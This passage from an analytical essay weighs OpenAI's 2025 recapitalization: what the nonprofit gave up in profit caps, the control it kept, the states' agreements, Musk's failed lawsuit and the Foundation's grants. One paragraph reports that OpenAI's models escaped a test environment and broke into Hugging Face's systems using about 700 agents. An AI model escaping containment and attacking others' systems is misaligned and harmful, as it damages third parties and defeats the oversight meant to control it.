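Given the $275 billion that OpenAI owed under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit breaks even on the exchange if OpenAI pays out about $363 billion over its lifetime. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion, the nonprofit gets $52 billion from its shares, compared with $4.4 billion under the old terms. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion, compared with $731 billion under the old terms.

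The escalator, which raised unpaid caps by 20 percent a year, changes the break-even point substantially. The table assumes that OpenAI pays nobody until the given number of increases has taken effect, then pays everything at once. All sums are in billions of dollars.

| Annual increases | Owed to capped holders (T) | Break-even payout | Nonprofit's part of $1 trillion, old terms | Nonprofit's part of $1 trillion, new terms |
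|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 363 | 731 | 260 |
| 5 | 684 | 904 | 331 | 260 |
| 10 | 1,703 | 2,250 | 22 | 260 |
| 15 | 4,237 | 5,600 | 22 | 260 |

If the first increase came in 2025, the tenth would have come in 2034. If the company had reinvested everything until then and afterwards paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $22 billion. From a payout of $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $9.7 trillion under the old terms with no increases and $5.9 trillion after fifteen increases, compared with $2.6 trillion under the new terms.

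The new stake is better for the public than the old residual if OpenAI does only moderately well or does well late, but worse if OpenAI succeeds early or on an enormous scale. The escalator had already made the residual much less valuable before the exchange, so part of the public's loss dates from 2023 and not from the recapitalization.

The nonprofit's possible loss is also much larger than its possible gain. It gains most when payouts exactly equal T. The gain is then 0.238T, or $65 billion with no increases and $405 billion after ten increases. The loss has no maximum, because past the break-even point it grows by 74 cents for every additional dollar OpenAI pays out.

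### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's simplifications hardly matter. One is the assumption that OpenAI would have paid everyone in proportion. Matt Levine's Bloomberg column *Money Stuff* (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes an order of payment in which the nonprofit's 2 percent began only after other holders had taken about $17.5 billion. The nonprofit would then have received about $1.7 billion of the first $100 billion, instead of the $2.2 billion in the model. It also makes little difference whether the nonprofit's own cap grew along with the others, because once payouts pass T the nonprofit gets everything the other holders can't take.

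Later investors matter much more. OpenAI raised $46 billion in the months to April 2025. If those investors had a cap of seven times their money, as Microsoft did, they would have added $322 billion to the claims ahead of the nonprofit. The break-even point would then be about $800 billion, even without the escalator. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current caps, so this estimate could be far too high or too low.

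The caps also rose with inflation, so it is simplest to read every sum above in 2025 prices. With inflation at 2 percent, ten increases would take T to about $2.1 trillion in nominal dollars.

One drawback of the new terms is dilution, the shrinking of a stake when a company issues new shares. Luciano-Adams reported testimony in May 2026 that the Foundation's stake was approaching $200 billion. OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so a 26 percent stake would have been worth $222 billion. The stake may therefore have already fallen to about 23 percent, unless the witness was using an older valuation. If it ends up at 20 percent, the Foundation will get $200 billion of every trillion dollars.

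The warrant improves the new terms for the nonprofit, but probably not by enough to replace the residual. Suppose OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the level at which the leaked figure put the warrant's value to the Foundation at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the caps had never increased, the nonprofit would get $4.7 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion from a 26 percent stake. The warrant would cover only a small part of that $3.4 trillion difference. After fifteen increases in the caps, however, the old terms would pay just $856 billion, less than the stake alone.

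The model also counts a dollar in 2045 as equal to a dollar today. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth 38 cents now. Discounting favours the exchange, because the residual would have come last.

The hardest problem is that V is profit actually paid out, whereas the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025 is a market price, which averages over many possible futures. In his column, Levine estimated Microsoft's share by applying the order of payment directly to OpenAI's 2024 valuation of $157 billion, and warned that this introduced some error. That error may be tolerable in estimating Microsoft's share, but it can be enormous in estimating the nonprofit's.

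Two hypothetical companies are each worth $500 billion. The first is certain to pay out $500 billion, while the second has a one in ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and will otherwise pay nothing. If the caps do not increase, the nonprofit's old claim is worth $231 billion in the first company and $473 billion in the second. The claim is worth more in the second because capped investors gain nothing from success beyond their caps, so nearly all the value of a long shot belongs to whoever owns the residual. A 26 percent stake is worth $130 billion in both companies.

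This explains why valuation experts could not say in 2024, as Transformer reported, whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. If a $157 billion company were certain to pay out its value, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $3.5 billion. If the same price reflected a one in ten chance of $1.57 trillion, the claim would be worth $130 billion. The experts needed to know how likely OpenAI was to reach such a high value, and they needed to see contracts that nobody had published.

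### The charge of theft

Mowshowitz puts the public's loss above $250 billion and thinks one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion, though he leaves the full calculation to others. He argues that most of OpenAI's expected profit lies beyond the first trillion dollars, and the old terms would have given that portion to the nonprofit. He is unimpressed that the Foundation did better than under the December 2024 plan, comparing the outcome to being robbed by a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half.

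Mowshowitz's lower figure is possible. For the nonprofit to lose $250 billion when it received $130 billion, its old claim must have been worth at least $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company. In the long shot described above, the claim was worth $473 billion. But Mowshowitz starts from Levine's figure of $272 billion for the total under the caps, which leaves out the caps' annual increases. He thinks the figure was too low even when Levine made it, and that equity sold since then must also be counted. Both corrections would put more claims ahead of the nonprofit's and so make its loss smaller. In the same long shot, fifteen annual increases would cut the old claim to $86 billion, less than the nonprofit received, and the exchange would have been a good deal for the public.

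His higher figure does not work at the October 2025 price, because it would make the old claim worth $630 billion, more than all of OpenAI. He had at first believed that the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share, and he later corrected this in the post. He also had in mind a stock market listing at $1 trillion. Putting that valuation straight into the model gives a loss of $471 billion with no increases and $71 billion after five.

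Mowshowitz also suspects that Microsoft got extra shares at the nonprofit's expense, but on this point he appears mistaken. OpenAI announced that Microsoft held 27 percent of the new company, or 32.5 percent before the effect of recent funding rounds. Mowshowitz reasons that giving the nonprofit 26 percent should have cut Microsoft's 32.5 percent to 24. However, the 32.5 percent figure excludes only the funding rounds and already accounts for the nonprofit's stake. Investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion and then up to $40 billion at $300 billion, which together would reduce a 32.5 percent stake to 27.0 percent.

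"Theft" is also an awkward word for a deal that the nonprofit's own board approved unanimously. A better complaint is that the board held the residual on behalf of people who had no say in the deal, and that nearly all the directors who gave it up would also sit on the board of the company that benefited.

### What control was worth

A buyer who wants to run a company usually pays more per share than one who only wants dividends. The extra amount is called a control premium. If a family bakery is worth $1 million, 10 percent might sell for $100,000 or less, but 51 percent might sell for $600,000, because the buyer can then choose the manager, change the menu or sell the building.

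OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business before the exchange, and Mowshowitz thinks that control alone should have entitled it to 20 to 40 percent of the new company. Shortly before the deal closed, according to Transformer, he argued that a fair deal would give the nonprofit more than half the shares. By his estimates, the 26 percent it received is roughly what it was owed for control, so it got nothing for giving up its claim to profits above the cap.

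But the Foundation kept some of its control. It still appoints the directors of the business, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model, so what it received should be weighed only against the control it gave up. Not For Private Gain, which called the new powers "a significant downgrade", gives the most useful comparison. The nonprofit used to manage the company, with profit subordinate to the mission in every decision. Now the mission has that priority only in safety and security decisions, so the Foundation has no such power over, for instance, prices or lobbying. OpenAI had also reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and the nonprofit has lost that right. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who signed the group's statement, regards the loss of exclusive control over AGI as a "poignant loss" for the public but the concessions on safety as a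 significant win.

If full control was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company and the nonprofit gave up half of it, the premium it was owed would be 10 to 20 percent, or $50 billion to $100 billion. The "half" is only a guess, but the estimate shows that the control premium alone can't settle whether the public gained or lost. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake would cover what it was owed if the residual was worth very little, but not if the residual was worth even a third of the company.

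Money may also be the wrong measure. A commercial buyer pays a premium for control because it can increase her profits. The nonprofit had to use its control for its mission, so it could have collected that premium only by giving up what made the control useful. Discussing the original plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui said the inside track to guide OpenAI's work was very hard to compensate for: "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare."

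In February 2025 Musk made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm, which Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* mentions in discussing the transition. The bid was more than three times the $30 billion stake that the press had reported a few weeks earlier, and equal to 62 percent of OpenAI's last confirmed valuation, or 29 percent of the $340 billion it was then reportedly seeking. It is poor evidence of what a disinterested buyer would pay, because Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, and a high bid made the restructuring more expensive for his rival even if no one accepted it. But it is still the only public offer for control and the residual together. By September, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, was promising the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion.

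### If AGI is worth quadrillions

The largest estimate of what the public gave up builds on work by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Using standard economic models, he estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, applied Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share and valued the company at $30.9 trillion. At that value, Lovely wrote, Microsoft would have received less than one percent under the old terms and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority.

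The model supports the claim about the nonprofit. If OpenAI paid out $30.9 trillion, the nonprofit would get $30.6 trillion under the old terms with no increases in the cap, or $26.8 trillion after fifteen annual increases. Its 26 percent stake would bring in $8 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. Shared among 8 billion people, $30.6 trillion is about $3,800 each and $8 trillion is about $1,000 each. The claim about Microsoft is less robust, because seven annual increases would take Microsoft's maximum past one percent.

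Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", though he might have been expected to welcome the figure. His many objections include diminishing returns to profits. He is right that nobody should treat $30.9 trillion as a forecast. At the top of Korinek's range, AGI would be worth hundreds of times the world's annual output, and governments would surely tax or regulate a company collecting a noticeable part of that.

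Still, a very unlikely outcome can matter if it is large enough. With no increases in the caps, the nonprofit would lose about $22.6 trillion in this one. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, the average loss from this possibility alone is $226 billion, more than three times the $65 billion that the nonprofit could gain at most from the exchange with the caps fixed. If the chance is one in a thousand, the average loss is $23 billion, and the exchange could easily be worth it.

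An average also leaves out the circumstances in which the money would arrive. If one company is paying out $30 trillion, AI is probably doing much of the work people used to be paid for. The residual would have been a kind of insurance, paying most in the future where the most people had lost their incomes. Those people would have had plenty of use for the money, even if a charity may reasonably care less about its ninth trillion dollars than about its first hundred billion.

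The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes at length, puts the loss far below quadrillions of dollars. It says that humanity voluntarily surrendered "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" to which it was already entitled. If the caps had never increased, a loss of that size would result from payouts of roughly $400 billion to $1.5 trillion, a reasonable range for a company that investors valued at $500 billion. After ten increases, though, the nonprofit would lose nothing until payouts passed $2.25 trillion.

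The Midas Project is less careful when it says that the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. That was true only if the cash flows were large enough. For the nonprofit to receive 80 percent of the total, OpenAI would have had to pay out over $1.3 trillion if the profit caps never rose, and more than $8 trillion after ten increases. The group also suggests that OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history", because the nonprofit gave away so much. But by any ordinary measure, a laboratory that took in $137 million in cash donations and ended up with $130 billion in shares has performed very well. Even Mowshowitz admits that the record looks better if one counts from the beginning.

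### A smaller share of a larger company

In its account of the structure, OpenAI argues that ordinary shares help the business grow and that the Foundation's resources now grow with it.

In the model, if OpenAI would have paid out $1 trillion under the old terms with no cap increases, it must pay out $2.8 trillion under the new terms for the nonprofit to do equally well. For larger sums, the required payout approaches 3.8 times the original. After five increases it falls to about 1.3 times, and after ten the nonprofit is better off even if the company pays out no more than it would have anyway. The argument is therefore strong if one expects OpenAI to pay late, but it requires a much larger total payout if one expects OpenAI to pay early.

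OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion in May 2026. But the October 2025 price already reflected investors' expectation that the exchange would happen, as defenders of the deal have pointed out against Mowshowitz. One of his readers wrote that an OpenAI unable to become a normal company would be worth less than the 26 percent anyway. That may be true, but nobody has seen what investors would pay for an OpenAI that kept its caps, and rival AI companies that had no caps to remove rose in value over the same period.

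Mowshowitz's best reply is that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps that earlier investors had signed. If new investors had received 30 percent of everything above the old caps, and those caps had not increased, a payout of $1 trillion would give the nonprofit about $514 billion, almost twice what it gets from its present stake. He also doubts that earlier investors would have demanded refunds, since they bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion and would be unlikely to want their money back when it was worth $500 billion.

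Levine had considered a similar arrangement a year before the deal. He noted in *Money Stuff* that OpenAI could become a for-profit company without converting Microsoft's claim, and that other shareholders could own what was left after Microsoft was paid. He thought this would be messy, because every new buyer would have to work out what Microsoft's unusual claim was worth, and that would make the shares hard to sell. This is a real drawback, particularly for a company that planned to list on the stock market. It is a reason to buy out the old claims at a good price for the nonprofit, but it doesn't show whether 26 percent was a good price.

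### The public evidence for a fair price

Levine also described how the two sides would negotiate such a price. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley would want to argue that profits would be modest, because Microsoft's percentage was highest in that case. OpenAI's bankers at Goldman Sachs would want to argue that profits would be enormous, so that Microsoft would hit its cap and deserve only a small share of the company. That was also the nonprofit's best argument. The nonprofit's difficulty was that employees and other investors had caps too, and every share it received was one that OpenAI could not give to them or sell.

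OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board. It does not name them or give their estimate.

The Delaware Department of Justice hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. The department lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the three concerns that guided its review. This is the best evidence that somebody without a stake in OpenAI checked the price, and it deserves some weight. But the department's announcement contains no valuation, and none of the eight commitments it lists concerns the size of the Foundation's stake.

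The California Attorney General's memorandum does not show that the state checked whether the exchange was fair. It contains the phrase "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view", but only among the things the state was relying on when it agreed not to object. The final paragraph adds that the state relied "expressly and solely" on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted to be true. This gives California something to hold OpenAI to if those assertions prove false. The memorandum gives no figure for the old claim, the new shares or the warrant.

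Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased with the outcome if the 26 percent stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, using the financial projections OpenAI showed its investors. That is a sensible test, though the group thought a match unlikely. Running it requires those projections, every holder's cap and the terms of the warrant, none of which OpenAI has published. California can still reopen the question if the valuation it saw proves incomplete, because it made its agreement conditional on OpenAI having left out no material fact.

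## Who can hold OpenAI to the promise

The board is best placed to make OpenAI share what it earns, but it also gave up the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps. If the board doesn't act, state attorneys general can sue, and a donor can try to. Members of the public can do little except appeal to someone with more power.

### The Foundation's board

The Foundation controls the business through Class N stock, which only it holds and which gives it the right to appoint and remove every director of the PBC. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar warned investors that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board.

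Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can also dismiss them. *Not For Private Gain* reports that, under the PBC's certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote, then while the Foundation holds 26 percent, the others would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to remove a director without its support. If the Foundation sold its stake, they would need only two thirds. They could then remove three directors a year from a board of nine, and could later remove replacements they disliked.

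Class N stock does not entitle the Foundation to any money. To raise money, the Foundation can sell ordinary shares or appoint directors who are willing to pay dividends. With its 26 percent stake, the Foundation would receive $1 billion only if the PBC paid about $3.85 billion to all its shareholders. The PBC's directors may also consider shareholders' interests when they decide on dividends, because dividend decisions are not safety or security decisions.

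The Foundation has a stronger claim to services. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. For example, if the Foundation wanted to offer free medical advice in poor countries, it could require the PBC to supply the model and some engineers. That would share the benefits of AI, and the claim becomes more valuable as the models improve.

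But most of the Foundation's directors would be making the request to themselves. OpenAI lists eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board. The company says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and it has a point, since directors who know the business can judge it better than outsiders who meet four times a year. The overlap becomes a problem when the two organisations' interests differ. A director who voted at the PBC against paying a dividend might then have to consider at the Foundation whether to replace herself for it. The agreements with the states require annual training on these divided duties. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can keep the duties separate, and argues that if they are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless". That power would then mainly protect the directors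 from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

### Legal control and usable control

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had more legal power over OpenAI than it has now, and it used that power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Employees, led by Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had raised concerns about Altman's honesty and his handling of safety and commercialization. On November 17 the board announced that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Brockman and Pachocki resigned the same day. Employees and investors pressed for Altman's return, Nadella mediated, and the board reinstated him on November 22.

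No court had ordered the directors to reinstate Sam Altman. They gave way because most of the staff were threatening to leave, and Microsoft already had access to much of the technology the staff had built. If the directors had refused, they could have kept full legal control of a laboratory with hardly any researchers.

A board's legal right to give an order is usable only if the board can also withstand the consequences. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the legal right but could not withstand the consequences of using it, and most of them lost their seats. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo is the only one of them still on the board.

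It is hard to say whether the Foundation's control has become easier to use since then. The Foundation is much richer and could sell some shares to hire its own lawyers and technical experts. But nearly all its wealth is in its OpenAI stake, worth close to $200 billion, so a public fight that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. It also hasn't hired many staff for oversight. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full time on supervising the PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

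The Foundation has had more success with a narrower power, its Safety and Security Committee's authority to require the PBC to hold back a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused delays in many other cases, and that it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that part of the Foundation's control works in practice, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. Delaying a product is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and no employee has to give up her job over it.

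A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in an attack involving about 700 AI agents. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. The public does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation, which is appropriate, but its part-time directors can stop a dangerous test only if someone tells them about it.

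### What the attorneys general obtained

During the restructuring, lawyers for Delaware and California argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Both attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duties. In principle, they could act if the directors kept people on the PBC's board who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

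The October 2025 agreements added specific terms. California's are in a contract with the nonprofit, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about it. Neither side can end the contract without the other's written consent. That makes it firmer than the Charter, which OpenAI wrote alone, or the profit caps, which OpenAI and its investors could change between themselves. Delaware attached much the same commitments to its decision not to object.

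The table lists the main California terms with the ratings that Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI in September 2026. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so it is a strict judge, but it rated OpenAI compliant where the evidence supported that.

| Subject | Term | Paragraph | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Foundation appoints PBC directors and can remove them | 2 | Compliant |
| Safety | PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | 8 | Potentially noncompliant |
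| Safety | Safety committee can halt a model's release | 11 | Compliant |
| Governance | Second director serves only on the Foundation's board | 14 | To be determined |
| Governance | Majority of PBC directors are independent | 15 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Sharing | PBC gives the Foundation staff and technology without charge | 13 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Sharing | PBC reports publicly on progress toward the mission | 17 | To be determined |

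Whether the PBC's board is independent depends on how strictly one defines independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so outsiders easily make up a majority. But Not For Private Gain points out that most directors have business ties to OpenAI or investments in the industry, and the board itself decides whether such ties matter.

Most of the terms concern who runs OpenAI and how it handles safety. Apart from the two terms listed under sharing, the closest to a duty to share is paragraph 6, which requires the Foundation to carry out its charitable purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured the Foundation access to the PBC's research, models and staff.

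The agreements with the two states set no minimum dividend, no date by which money must reach anyone and no minimum for the Foundation's percentage. As under the old contracts, OpenAI could reinvest all its profits indefinitely without breaking them. An attorney general could still argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their general duty to the mission, but the directors could reasonably answer that a growing company would do more for humanity later. A judge with no figure to measure OpenAI's conduct against would probably be reluctant to overrule them.

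The states' right to advance notice has the same gap. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a serious reduction in its Class N rights. California can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. These terms help protect the Foundation's control. But if the PBC left the Class N rights alone and sold enough new shares to cut the Foundation's stake to 10 percent, that alone would not seem to require notice. California also can't veto a proposal itself, so if it objects and OpenAI goes ahead anyway, it has to persuade a court.

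### The terms that have come due

Two of the commitments had a deadline in late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization.

The first was to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board. As of September, OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but had put each on both boards. The Foundation then announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend. He joined the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. By November, OpenAI listed him as a Foundation director, but it is unclear whether he took his seat before the deadline.

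Christiano's appointment fits Delaware's wording, which calls for at least two directors outside the PBC's board. California's wording refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the PBC's board. If it means a director at the time of the deadline, he does. The Foundation said his appointment built on its commitments to the two states, but not that it fulfilled this one. OpenAI's description of its structure still says a second director "will" make the move.

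I doubt either state would go to court over this. Christiano has spent his career on the dangers the committee is supposed to watch for, and Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. He also works at the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment probably serves the public better than moving an existing director would have. But two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the nine who sit on both boards.

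The other commitment was that the PBC would publish an annual report. OpenAI had published none by September, and it is unclear whether one appeared by the end of October. Not For Private Gain had asked that the report cover eight subjects, including how the safety committee had used its powers and whether the Foundation's control would survive a stock market listing. The memorandum requires only that the PBC's reports "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". OpenAI could therefore fill a report with accounts of patients and students ChatGPT had helped without saying how much money had gone to the Foundation.

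The deadline for the second director shows that the states could write a term that anyone could check. They could have done the same for money, for instance by requiring the PBC to pay the Foundation a stated share of its profits from 2030. The PBC would have owed nothing until it made a profit, which would have met OpenAI's fair objection, had it raised one, that a company losing billions of dollars can't sensibly promise dividends.

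California may be looking into OpenAI further. Bracy and Aguilar reported in July 2026 that the attorney general's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" into the company in response to their coalition's public records request. Their account appears to be the only public one, and they did not say what the investigation was about. Government offices often withhold records by citing an open investigation, so the phrase could refer to a serious inquiry or to little more than the monitoring that the memorandum provides for.

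Both offices have said they will act if they need to. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". Yet Not For Private Gain's term-by-term review of the agreements, published in September, mentions no enforcement action by either state. Some of the offices' work may be out of public view, since senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter and nothing about those meetings is public.

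The states also have reasons to be gentle with OpenAI. The memorandum opens with clauses on how the company benefits California, including thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact. An attorney general who pushes OpenAI too hard risks losing some of those benefits to another state. The people hurt by that loss would be California voters, while most people exposed to the risks of AI don't vote there.

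### Donors, and Musk's lawsuit

Donors to American charities usually have to leave enforcement to the attorney general unless they kept some right over the gift in writing. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million, tried to get around this by arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust that OpenAI's leaders had a duty to protect.

Musk filed his federal case in August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused him a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the restructuring until the trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring seven months later, before the case was heard. In January 2026 the judge ordered a trial, rejecting OpenAI's argument that he had so clearly sued too late that no jury was needed.

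To win on his main claim, Musk would have needed to prove that his communications with Altman and Brockman around OpenAI's founding had established a charitable trust, and that the two men had then violated it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*). His lawyer Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI argued that Musk had donated without conditions (The Decoder, 2026). Musk also accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them break the trust.

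The case ended on timing. A donor has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so Musk would lose if the harm he complained of had happened before August 5, 2021. The American Bazaar gives later cut-off dates for his other two claims, in November 2021 and August 2022. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which in his view removed the profit caps. The caps remained, though they were due to rise. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019.

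On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI after less than two hours of deliberation. They had heard three weeks of testimony, some of it about how much investors stood to gain. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Nobody decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury got no further than the first question on the verdict form. Savitt, for OpenAI, called the result substantive, "not a technical decision", and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Molo, for Musk, said it rested on a technical defence and that the evidence of a breach was strong.

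Savitt is right that the jury had to settle a real dispute about what had happened and when. But its finding that Musk sued too late doesn't settle whether he had a valid claim, so OpenAI can't fairly cite the verdict as proof that it kept its promise. Musk went too far in the other direction when he wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. The jury did not find that they had, and it disagreed with him about the timing.

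Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the verdict would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The status of the appeal is unclear. Its prospects looked poor from the start, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding of fact.

His worry about the precedent has some merit, even for people who doubt his motives, because a time limit on lawsuits suits a single theft better than an arrangement that gets slightly worse every few years. OpenAI changed its promise in steps. A donor who had sued over the original cap in 2019 would have had trouble showing that anyone had lost anything. The loss became much easier to argue once the caps began to rise and then disappeared, but by then the time limit had been running for years.

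Another donor might still have time to challenge the recapitalization. If a court treated it as a separate breach with its own three-year limit, the deadline would be October 2028. The donor would still have to show that her gift created a trust, and she would be challenging a deal that two attorneys general had reviewed and not blocked.

The dismissal also left the remedy undecided. Musk wanted the court to change OpenAI's leadership and structure and to direct any damages to a charitable trust. His expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had reached its verdict.

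### The public

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but that does not give everyone standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Limiting who can sue keeps charities from spending their donations on lawyers, as a cancer charity soon would if any patient who disliked one of its grants could sue. American courts sometimes make an exception for a small group with a definite interest, such as the residents of a charitable home that the trustees want to close. The people exposed to the risks of AI are neither few nor clearly defined, so this exception probably would not cover them.

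They therefore depend on the attorneys general. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an AI system is one of the beneficiaries Jennings represents, but she can't vote for Jennings or force her to act. She could sue OpenAI if one of its products injured her, but that claim would give her no right to a share of the company's gains.

People without standing can petition someone who has it, and this has worked better than one might expect. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control within weeks of the San Francisco Foundation petition and Not For Private Gain's open letter, although it told California that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". The petitioners can't take all the credit, since both states were already investigating, but they gave the officials arguments and some political support. They did not get the transfer of assets they had asked for.

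Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has since written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, urging it to make OpenAI disclose all the risks in its governance, and what they could cost investors, before listing its shares. The coalition asked the commission to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had done so. Bracy and Aguilar, who described the letter in July 2026, wrote that OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a charity to go public, and that investors might not realise that the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price. They also noted that OpenAI's certificate does not define the "safety and security" decisions over which the Foundation has authority.

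This approach is clever because the commission has real power over a company that wants to sell shares. But its job is to protect investors, who may well conclude from such a disclosure that the charity should have less control. The commission can make OpenAI explain its promise to the public but can't make OpenAI keep it. Even the disclosure is uncertain. Bracy and Aguilar complained that the commission was proposing to ask less of companies with higher valuations. A full filing could still benefit the public by revealing the terms of the Foundation's warrant and of the safety committee's contract with the PBC.

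A listing would also create another way to take OpenAI to court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public benefit against their own interests, and in a private company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough, which a group of charities could afford. But the group would have to sue as an investor, and the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would have approved it.

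## What has been shared so far

OpenAI could spread the benefits of AI by giving away money, letting people use its products, or giving them a say in how AI is used. People call all three "benefit", but OpenAI's record on each is very different. A teacher in Lagos might get hours of free help from ChatGPT every week without receiving any money from the OpenAI Foundation or having any influence over the next model.

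### The money given away in 2025

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 covers its first weeks as a major shareholder. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, or $167 billion in all. It granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year. That is about 0.025 percent of its holdings, or $1 for every $4,000.

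The comparison is harsh, because the Foundation had owned its shares for only nine weeks, since October 28. The shares are also hard to sell, because OpenAI is not listed on a stock market and the Foundation would have to find private buyers for any large block. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the Foundation's endowment as "a single, illiquid stake". The $41 million was also much more than the $7.6 million in grants that OpenAI reported the year before. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) traces the low spending to 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit company and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million.

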